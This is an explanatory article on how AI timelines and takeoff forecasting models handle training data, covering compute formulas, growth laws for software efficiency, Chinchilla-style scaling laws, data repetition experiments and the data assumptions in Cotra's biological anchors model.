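# How models of AI timelines and takeoff treat training data

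## What these models calculate and where data can enter

Quantitative models of AI progress are sets of equations that forecast when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and how fast they will improve after that. According to the history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's in 1988 and expected human-level AI in 2010. Today's forecasting models rest mainly on the computing power that developers use for training and the rate at which researchers learn to get more out of it. AI systems also need data to learn from. Some forecasting models include data separately in their equations, while others leave it out and in effect assume that there will be enough.

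### Compute, parameters and tokens

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a long calculation with billions of numbers, called parameters (N), that are adjusted in training. In pretraining, the first phase, the model goes through text from websites, books and computer code and predicts each next token, usually a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) defines a token as the smallest fragment of data that a system can process. The amount of training data, D, is measured in tokens.

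Training compute (T) is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. For the usual kind of language model, it is approximately T = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program calculates how to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations. The formula ties data to compute. A developer with ten times the compute can train a model ten times larger, use ten times as many tokens, or increase both by less. If no new text is available, the extra compute has to go into more parameters or into training on the same text again.

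Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The AI model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, a verifier (a test, a rubric or a judge) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tasks and reliable ways of scoring them are scarcer here than text. RL has become a large part of how AI improves. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. At roughly that time, leading developers turned to RL and to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing is consistent with these changes causing the acceleration, but does not establish that they did.

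### Timelines and takeoff

A timelines model estimates when AI will reach a given capability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does this for the "Automated Coder", its name for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update shortened the group's timelines slightly again.

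A takeoff model starts from a milestone and calculates the pace of progress afterwards. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, and got a median of about three years. A takeoff that starts later can be faster than one that starts earlier. The AI Futures Project calculates both the start date and the speed from one set of equations. In some of its simulations, AI goes from fully automating AI research to superintelligence in months; in others, progress stalls until more compute arrives.

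A shortage of data can affect a model's timeline without affecting its takeoff speed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that code is abundant but examples of good research judgement are scarce. This shortage could delay the first AI system able to replace human researchers, but the pace of progress after that depends more on whether the system can make its own training material.

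Forecasters of both kinds need a scale for measuring capability, and many use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency (T × A). Software efficiency (A) is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If a new training method gives the same result with half the operations, A doubles and each operation counts double. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that A grows about sixfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training needed to match the early language model GPT-2, which is only about 2.5-fold a year. The two figures use different measures of capability. Epoch AI tracked performance across many tests at the frontier, while the GPT-2 figure concerns text prediction at a level that developers passed long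 ago.

Effective compute is convenient because it combines gains from more chips, better algorithms and cleaner text into one number. But a tenfold rise in that number doesn't show which of these produced it, or whether there was enough text for the larger training run. Using effective compute as the only measure of capability therefore involves a data-sufficiency assumption, often unstated, that enough suitable data will exist for any training run the compute budget allows.

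### The simplest growth law

To forecast A itself, takeoff modellers borrow from the economics of innovation. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how it carries over to AI. In Jones's equation the rate of improvement depends on the amount of research labour L and on how far the technology has already come:

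dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much research output grows when more researchers work at the same time. Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Now let AI do all the research. If K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, and software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them, then L = KA. Putting this into the equation gives the growth law:

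dA/dt = δ(KA)^λ A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A turns it into a growth rate:

(1/A) dA/dt = δK^λ A^(λ−β)

With K fixed, only A^(λ−β) changes on the right-hand side. If λ is larger than β, each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. Progress therefore accelerates when r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research.

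When research labour grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, settles at rg, so each doubling of cumulative research effort brings r doublings of A. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio r from the record of human research, before AI takes over the work.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers because ideas have become harder to find, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes 75 per cent as long as the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In the growth law, this corresponds to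 λ = 1, β ≈ 0.58 and r ≈ 1.7. If the number of papers needed triples each time instead, from two to six to eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Then r is about 0.63 and progress slows. Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite in the first case, and Ord takes that result as a sign that the equation stops describing reality at some earlier point.

Empirical estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) averages figures from three areas of AI research and gets λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But in two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for r extends below 1. A λ of 1.40 is also hard to reconcile with researchers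 duplicating each other's work, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, each doubling takes about 82 per cent as long as the last, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

The law simplifies in two ways. First, it describes full automation, which AI research has not yet reached. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Second, the law combines two kinds of improvement in A, doing old tasks more efficiently and doing new ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) raises this objection to this whole family of equations. Ord goes further and says that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an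 explosion of labour, not of intelligence.

The law has no term for data. Chan and colleagues say they leave out data and compute bottlenecks for simplicity. This omission matters in the step L = KA, where every gain in efficiency becomes an equal percentage gain in research labour. Suppose instead that the AI researchers lacked training material on the newest techniques, and that a 1 per cent rise in A added only 0.7 per cent to useful research labour. The 1.40 in the estimate above would fall to 0.98, just under the β of 1.01, and progress would no longer accelerate. The 0.7 is invented, but it shows how small a shortfall could end the acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' equations, data, training compute and software efficiency together determine how capable AI is, and that capability then drives further research.

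### When one input can replace another

A shortage of data can stop progress or only make it more expensive, depending on how well other inputs can replace data. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (σ). When one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, a cost-minimising producer raises the ratio of the cheaper input to the other by σ per cent.

Petrol from one filling station is a perfect substitute for petrol from another. A car runs equally well on either, so a driver can buy all of it from the cheaper station, and σ is infinite. Bicycle frames and wheels are used in fixed proportions. Each frame needs two wheels, so extra frames without wheels add no bicycles, and σ is zero.

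Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between, and the dividing line is 1. A standard production function (a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs) makes this concrete. Measure compute T and data D relative to today's levels, give them equal weight, and let capability be

Y = (½T^s + ½D^s)^(1/s), with s = 1 − 1/σ

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of T × D. The table shows the result when compute rises a hundredfold and data stays constant.

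| σ between compute and data | Capability, relative to today | Ceiling if compute keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 30 | none |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | none |

If σ is below 1, the scarce input sets a limit that adding compute cannot overcome. If it is above 1, progress can continue with more compute alone, though less efficiently. Nobody has established the value of σ for AI. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see signs of both patterns, because the most advanced systems need huge amounts of both compute and data, yet developers can also use compute to generate synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). They think synthetic data cannot fully replace varied real-world data, especially for rare cases and unfamiliar fields. σ therefore probably differs between fields, and a single value for all of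 AI would average over very different situations.

### Three kinds of shortage, four treatments

Forethought distinguishes between shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. More articles of the kind already on Wikipedia would add quantity. Replacing mediocre solutions to hard mathematics problems with step-by-step expert ones would improve quality. A developer with thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them lacks coverage of that skill.

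D counts tokens, so it measures the quantity of data. Better data lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so higher quality appears as a rise in A, just as a better algorithm would. Neither D nor A naturally represents coverage. A system with no training data on factory work does not learn it from another trillion tokens of news, and a forecasting model with one number for capability cannot represent an AI that is excellent at programming but very bad at running a factory.

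Forecasters and economists have treated data in four ways. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, the size of the AI model determines how much data its training requires. Other forecasters count data as part of software efficiency. The AI Futures Project, for example, assumes that data progress stays proportional to algorithmic progress. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas want data to be a separate input alongside capital, labour and technology, and leave open how far compute can replace it. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for data being a by-product of economic activity. More capable AI raises output, the larger economy generates more data, and that data makes the next AI systems more capable.

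## How far more compute can make up for less data

Training experiments are the most direct evidence on how well compute can replace data. Researchers have trained hundreds of small language models on different amounts of text, and the formula they fitted to the results implies an elasticity of substitution below 1. The formula assumes that a model sees each text about once. In later experiments, researchers trained models on the same text many times and got several times more benefit from it, but this took much more compute.

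### The loss law

These experiments measure loss, the average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. They fitted this law to the final losses:

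L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. Many different words can follow "she opened the", so even an ideal predictor would often be wrong. a/N^p is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and b/D^q is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents p and q determine how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. If q is 0.35, doubling the text cuts the data term by about a fifth.

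Researchers often call this the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but was four times as large and was trained on about a fifth as much text.

The original estimates were E = 1.69, p = 0.34 and q = 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the law and got E = 1.82, p = 0.35 and q = 0.37. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The correction makes extra text more useful, because halving the data term takes less than 7 times as much text with the new q, compared with about 11 times as much with the old q.

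For Chinchilla itself, the corrected law gives 1.82 for E, 0.08 for the model term and 0.075 for the data term, a total of about 1.97. Forecasters need the law for training runs far larger than those it was fitted to, and how well it carries over to them is uncertain. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the law fits the original runs well but predicts less accurately the further it is extrapolated in compute.

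### Why model size and data are complements

Suppose a developer has 1.4 trillion tokens and cannot get more. Adding parameters shrinks a/N^p towards zero but does not change b/D^q, so loss cannot fall below E + b/D^q, which is about 1.89 here.

Economists would call the loss law a production function with N and D as inputs. Output has to rise as loss falls, and when the two exponents are equal, a convenient measure is Y = (L − E)^(−1/p). Substituting the loss law gives

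Y = (aN^(−p) + bD^(−p))^(−1/p)

This has the same form as the constant-elasticity function introduced earlier, with s = −p and different weights. Since s = 1 − 1/σ, the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 + p), which is about 0.74 when p = 0.35. The choice of Y does not affect σ, because σ depends only on which combinations of N and D give the same loss.

The experiments roughly support the assumption of equal exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues' two estimates differ by less than their margin of error. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), which re-extracted the data from the same chart, also supports increasing parameters and tokens at the same rate as compute grows. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

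Because σ is below 1, model size and data are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. Scarce data also limits how much more compute can help. The elasticity of substitution between total compute and data varies, because processing each token also takes compute, but it stays below 0.74 when data is scarce.

### A worked example

Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and we start from the compute-optimal point, the split between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Because the exponents are equal, the model term and the data term are equal at this point. If we set their sum to 1, each is 0.5.

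Halving the data raises the data term by a factor of 2^0.35, from 0.5 to 0.637. To keep the loss unchanged, the model term has to fall to 0.363, which takes 2.5 times as many parameters. Since T = 6ND, a model 2.5 times as large trained on half the tokens needs 1.25 times the compute. The table repeats the calculation for larger cuts.

| Text available | Parameters needed | Training compute needed |
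|---|---|---|
| All | 1× | 1× |
| 1/2 | 2.5× | 1.25× |
| 1/4 | 16× | 4× |
| 1/6 | 360× | 60× |
| 1/7 | 42,000× | 6,000× |
| 1/8 | no number is enough | no amount is enough |

A mild shortage of text takes little extra compute to offset, but the compute needed then climbs steeply. When the text falls to 1/7.2 of its original amount, the data term alone uses up the whole allowance of 1, and no amount of compute can make up for the shortage. The exact limit depends on the fit, and is 1/7.1 with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents and 1/8.5 with the original ones. With the original exponents, an eighth of the text would just be enough, given about 2,000 times the compute.

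For takeoff models, the parameter column may matter more than the compute column. A developer trains a model once but runs it continuously as an AI researcher, and the compute needed to run it is roughly proportional to its size. If a developer has only a quarter of the text and needs a model 16 times larger to compensate, the same chips can run only a sixteenth as many AI researchers.

Many developers could manage with somewhat less text, because they use much more than the compute-optimal amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the smallest Llama 3 model, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter. Developers do this to get small models that are cheap to run. In a shortage, they could go back to training larger models on fewer tokens. This would at first save training compute, but the models would cost more to run.

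The law also limits how much more compute can reduce loss if the supply of text stays constant. Starting from the compute-optimal point, unlimited parameters would remove the model term, which would halve the reducible loss, L − E. A developer who could increase text and parameters together would get the same improvement with about 52 times the compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put growth at fourfold a year for pretraining compute and only 3 per cent a year for web text. At that rate of compute growth, a 52-fold increase takes just under three years. If developers used each text only once, unlimited compute without new text would therefore lower loss by about as much as three years of ordinary progress.

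Kasy's *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) concludes from laws of this kind that data availability is the most fundamental constraint on AI and that the industry's workarounds will not overcome it. Whether this is right depends partly on how much more developers can get out of text they already have.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest way to stretch limited data is to train on the same text more than once. Each full pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of this in large language models. It compared repeated text with fresh text by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 epochs.

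The first few repeats turned out to be almost as good as new text. When their largest model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than after one pass over 178 billion. Further repeats were worth less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues described this by replacing D in the loss law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that they estimated at about 15. With few repeats, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed. As R grows, D′ levels off at about 16 times U. They found that parameters beyond the compute-optimal number lose value in a similar way, and sooner. Together, the two limits imply that training on a fixed dataset with unlimited compute is at most equivalent to a compute-optimal run that uses about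 ten times as much text once.

In this formula, extra training can become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model trained too many times on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and, when fitting the formula, excluded the runs where they could identify it.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each result with a single pass over the same text and with training on an equal amount of fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300 tokens per parameter. In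 about a quarter of the cases they could compare, repeating the text produced a worse model than a single pass.

They then estimated that, with 500 million unique tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs would reach the lowest loss. That run takes about 40 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass over the same text. More compute can partly make up for missing text up to that point, but within the range they studied, any further compute raised the loss, whether it went into parameters or epochs.

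The order of the repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the dataset several times in a row before moving on, loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the same repeats over the whole run. The loss law cannot represent this difference because its only inputs are the numbers of parameters and tokens.

### Better training methods for scarce data

Chai and Xiong used the same training recipe throughout, and overfitting depends heavily on the recipe. Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With standard methods, including repeated passes over the data, the lowest loss they could reach was 3.75, and making the model larger eventually made it worse.

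They first increased weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, which makes memorising harder. For the largest models, the best value was 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as they raised the parameter count to 140 times the compute-optimal level, towards a projected limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Such an ensemble does better than one large model, probably because each member picks up different patterns. The projected loss for an unlimited number of models of unlimited size was 3.17.

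The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. This estimate comes from extrapolating both the size and the number of models to infinity. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the standard recipe would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. Training it took thousands of times as much compute as a compute-optimal single pass over the same tokens. Running five models instead of one also takes more compute, although Kim and colleagues could transfer most of an ensemble's advantage to a single small model by training it partly on text the ensemble had generated.

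The advantage was about as large with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. If it holds at the scale of today's largest models, these methods would multiply the value of a dataset by a constant, but the supply of data would still limit training. When compute grows fourfold a year, the compute-optimal amount of text doubles each year, so a one-off fivefold gain would postpone the shortage by a little over two years. This is in addition to the gain from repeating text, because the standard recipe already includes repetition.

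Other methods add smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens from the model during part of its training. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

Their results also raise a problem for the loss law itself. Because the Chinchilla law simply adds the model term and the data term, a cut from 400 million to 100 million unique tokens should raise the loss of a small model and a large one by the same amount. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the large models lost more. A law of the following form, where the three exponents depend on two fitted numbers, described the results much better:

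L = E + (a/N^m + b/U^n)^k

After both laws were fitted to the smaller datasets, the new law predicted the losses for 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

In the Chinchilla law, the same exponents determine how quickly returns diminish and how easily parameters replace data. In the new law, the outer exponent k affects only the returns, while the elasticity of substitution depends on m and n. Xu and colleagues also tested a simpler version with m set to 1, which also fits better than Chinchilla's law and implies an elasticity of about 0.5. Better training methods make each token more valuable, but these experiments provide no evidence that they also make model size a better substitute for text. The elasticity may even be lower than 0.74.

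All of this comes from small experiments. Kim and colleagues used at most 1.6 billion unique tokens in their tests of training from scratch, about a thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on in 2022. The two groups' equations give very different losses for unlimited parameters and unlimited text, which shows the danger of extrapolating. Kim and colleagues get 1.89 to 1.96, and Xu and colleagues get 0.31, although both groups took their web text from the same collection.

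### From loss to capability

Models with a lower loss usually do better on other tests. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble beat their best model without strong weight decay by 9 per cent on average on three tests of basic science and everyday reasoning. They also gave an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model extra training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three maths tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens got 39.2 per cent. They count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

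That figure probably overstates what ensembles and repetition can do, because the run on 73 billion tokens used the dataset creators' original settings. Changing one of these, the number of examples the model processes between updates, had already raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. The same change might also have raised the score with the full dataset.

Xu and colleagues' results on other tests are harder to interpret. Their method raised the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 45 to 55 per cent, but guessing would score 50. Changes on the remaining tests were small, and some were negative.

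Loss is an average over all tokens, so a comma counts as much as a token in the decisive step of a proof. Of the 0.1 per cent of tokens where Xu and colleagues' method helped most, about 63 per cent were continuations of words and 12 per cent were punctuation marks, often in text with rare names or mixed scripts. Two models could have the same loss on web text and differ greatly in their ability to plan an experiment. The law also covers only pretraining, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a shortage of RL tasks would slow progress.

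Even where loss and capability move together, nobody has a reliable formula for converting one into the other. According to the scaling law, more parameters and more text could lower Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 by at most 8 per cent, to the irreducible 1.82. Forecasters largely have to assume how much useful work that reduction would bring.

In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build an economic model in which data limits AI. They assume that AI's productivity at a task is the reciprocal of its loss, possibly raised to some power, and they call this assumption "substantial". They also leave out the irreducible loss, E, so productivity can grow without limit. If they had kept E, the reciprocal of Chinchilla's loss could rise by only about 9 per cent, however much data the economy produced. Neither version is based on evidence about how loss relates to economic output.

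### No measured elasticity for whole firms

The loss law gives data a marginal product, but in units of loss. For a model like Chinchilla, 10 per cent more text would lower the loss from about 1.974 to 1.971. A firm deciding how much to spend on data needs to know how much revenue that improvement would bring, and an economist adding data to a growth model needs to know the same for many firms.

Nobody has published an estimate of how far more compute can make up for less data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the elasticities between data and other inputs "empirically undetermined". They think the ideal evidence would be a record of each AI firm's training datasets, its models' performance and the revenue those models brought in. Firms do not release such records.

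Data prices do not show how far compute can replace data, because data rarely has a price per token. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's own services. Lump sums like these do not show how much less text the buyer would use if text cost more. The same archive is also worth less to a company that already holds similar material, and most agreements are private.

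A firm also has more ways to make up for scarce data than a researcher who varies only N and D. It can buy better text instead of more text, hire experts to write new material, generate data with its own models, or have its staff work on training methods like Kim and colleagues'. The elasticity is therefore probably higher for a whole firm than in the loss law, but nobody knows whether it is above 1.

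Oderinwale and Kazlauskas suggest three sources of better evidence: controlled training experiments, cases where firms suddenly gain or lose access to data, and firms' own spending decisions. For example, if a large website blocked some AI companies' crawlers but not others', economists could compare how the companies' later models performed and what they bought instead. Until someone does such studies, a forecaster who needs a value of σ for data has to take one from small pretraining experiments or guess.

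## Data requirements derived from model size in the biological anchors model

The biological anchors model allows no trade-off between parameters and data, so it has no elasticity of substitution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out to estimate when a developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how large such a model would have to be, and then how much data a model of that size needs. Data affects her answer only because processing it takes compute.

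### From the brain to training compute

Cotra's central estimate is that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. She assumes a transformative model would use ten times as many, 10^16 per subjective second, to allow for AI designs being somewhat less efficient than the brain. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which is three or four words when reading.

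Cotra then converted operations to parameters. Neural networks usually perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and she thought a transformative model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second. She settled on about 30 operations per parameter per second, which gives N = 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

A scaling law then gives the number of training samples as 1,700 × N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N raises the number of samples by 74 per cent. For 3 × 10^14 parameters, the law gives about 650 trillion samples, or roughly two per parameter.

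The last step converts samples into experience. A sample can be a single word or a year of work, depending on how long the model has to wait for a useful learning signal. This is the horizon length, H. Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can learn from every word, while one that answers true-or-false questions about sentences gets a signal once per sentence. With F for operations per subjective second, the formula for training compute is

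T = F × H × 1,700 × N^0.8

Model size counts twice. A brain estimate ten times higher raises both F and N tenfold, so training compute rises about 63-fold.

### One model at four horizons

The table shows the formula's results for the same model, with F = 10^16 and N = 3 × 10^14, when only the horizon changes. The last three rows use the middle of the ranges that Cotra calls short, medium and long.

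| Horizon length | Total experience (subjective years) | Operations by the formula | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 million | 6.5 × 10^30 | – |
| 32 seconds (short) | 660 million | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| 8.8 hours (medium) | 650 billion | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 1 year (long) | 650 trillion | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

Cotra's medians are lower, probably because she combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying central values. The short-horizon median in Epoch AI's summary of the report is about 10^32, which is closer to the product of the central values. In both sets of figures, changing the horizon changes the requirement by six or seven orders of magnitude for the same model size.

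Even the first row requires 20 million years of experience. If all of it were reading, that would be about 2 quadrillion tokens, some 140 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

### Why the horizon could be seconds or years

Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts with sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She thought researchers were unlikely to write such a learning algorithm by hand, so they would have to train a model to learn well, which is called meta-learning.

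Finding out which of two similar models learns a profession faster could take as long as learning the profession. Evolution was probably subject to the same kind of delay, since natural selection acted on animals' ability to learn over generations lasting months or years. Cotra therefore treated a horizon of months or years as the default.

She also gave several reasons why it could be much shorter. People can reward a step that looks sensible without waiting for its consequences, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and some skills learned on short problems carry over to long ones. Once a model has learned the details from many short examples, long-term strategy may be simple enough to learn from a few long ones.

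Real training would mix horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In one of Cotra's calculations, horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20 per cent, and nobody had evidence for either figure.

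### Data has no price in the model

The formula counts only the operations a model performs while processing experience, not the work of collecting, creating or checking that experience. Cotra gives the example of a small model, with 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour, that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. It needs about 65 billion samples, or more than 7 million years of play. The compute would have cost about $200 million in 2020, excluding the cost of making enough different games for that much play.

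Cotra discussed the compute needed to run training environments in a passage quoted in the discussion of *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report on AI timelines*. She considered it negligible for text, images and video. In game-playing systems, the game took roughly as much compute as the player. She expected the player to account for most of the compute as models grew, so she added no term for the environment. Her reasoning covers the compute needed to run a simulated world, but not the work of designing one that teaches the right skills.

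Cotra also accepted that her probabilities should come down somewhat, in case datasets and environments were not ready when the compute was, but she did not estimate by how much. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she gave possible bottlenecks in data and environments as a reason transformative AI might arrive later than her median. The model's 10 per cent chance that none of the anchors is enough does not cover a data shortage, although some defenders of the model have suggested that it does. Cotra defined it as the chance of failure "even given access to the requisite data and environments".

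Another defence is that companies can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend another $1 billion on hiring 2,000 professionals for five years to write examples and build environments. At 2,000 hours a year each, they would produce 20 million hours of work. At the medium horizon, the formula requires almost 6 × 10^15 hours of experience, about 300 million times as much. The defence therefore works only if software generates nearly all the experience, or if expert examples are far more useful for training than the formula assumes. Cotra wrote that, at long horizons, people could interact with the model for only a tiny proportion of its training. In her forecast, the price of compute also halves about every 2.5 years, but an hour of a professional's time doesn't get cheaper.

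Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* includes hard-to-get data and environments among the things the biological anchors model leaves out, though he still finds the model useful for setting bounds. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable could serve as a rough latest date for transformative AI. This reasoning assumes that enough data will exist by then, since the approach needs data as well as affordable compute.

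### One lifetime or all of evolution

Cotra gave 65 per cent of the weight to the three neural network anchors described so far. The others use different facts of biology.

| Anchor | Source of the requirement | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per sample | 10^31 | 20% |
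| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per sample | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per sample | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per sample | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors estimate total compute directly, without calculating a number of samples. For the lifetime anchor, a brain that does 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds does a total of 10^24. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI systems already needed far more experience than people. GPT-3 had trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. She then raised the median again, to 10^28, because companies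 would probably have built transformative AI already if so little compute were enough.

For evolution, she assumed 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a small worm's, performing 10,000 operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 operations. The two anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart before any adjustment. Experience differs even more, from a billion seconds for one person to 10^37 animal-seconds for evolution.

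Which of them is the better guide to data depends on how much of a person's ability to learn comes from evolution. Readers debated this in the comments on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Some argued that a newborn's brain resembles a network that has already been pretrained, so a lifetime is only the last part of the training data. Others argued that the genome is far too small to specify the brain's connections, so nearly all of that information has to come from experience. Both can be true if people mainly inherit a good way of learning.

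Roodman (2021), in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, proposed a model of this kind with two training stages. In the first, an individual learns within one lifetime. The second adjusts the settings of that learning across many lifetimes. The second stage has a very long horizon, but it may have far fewer parameters to adjust and so need far fewer samples.

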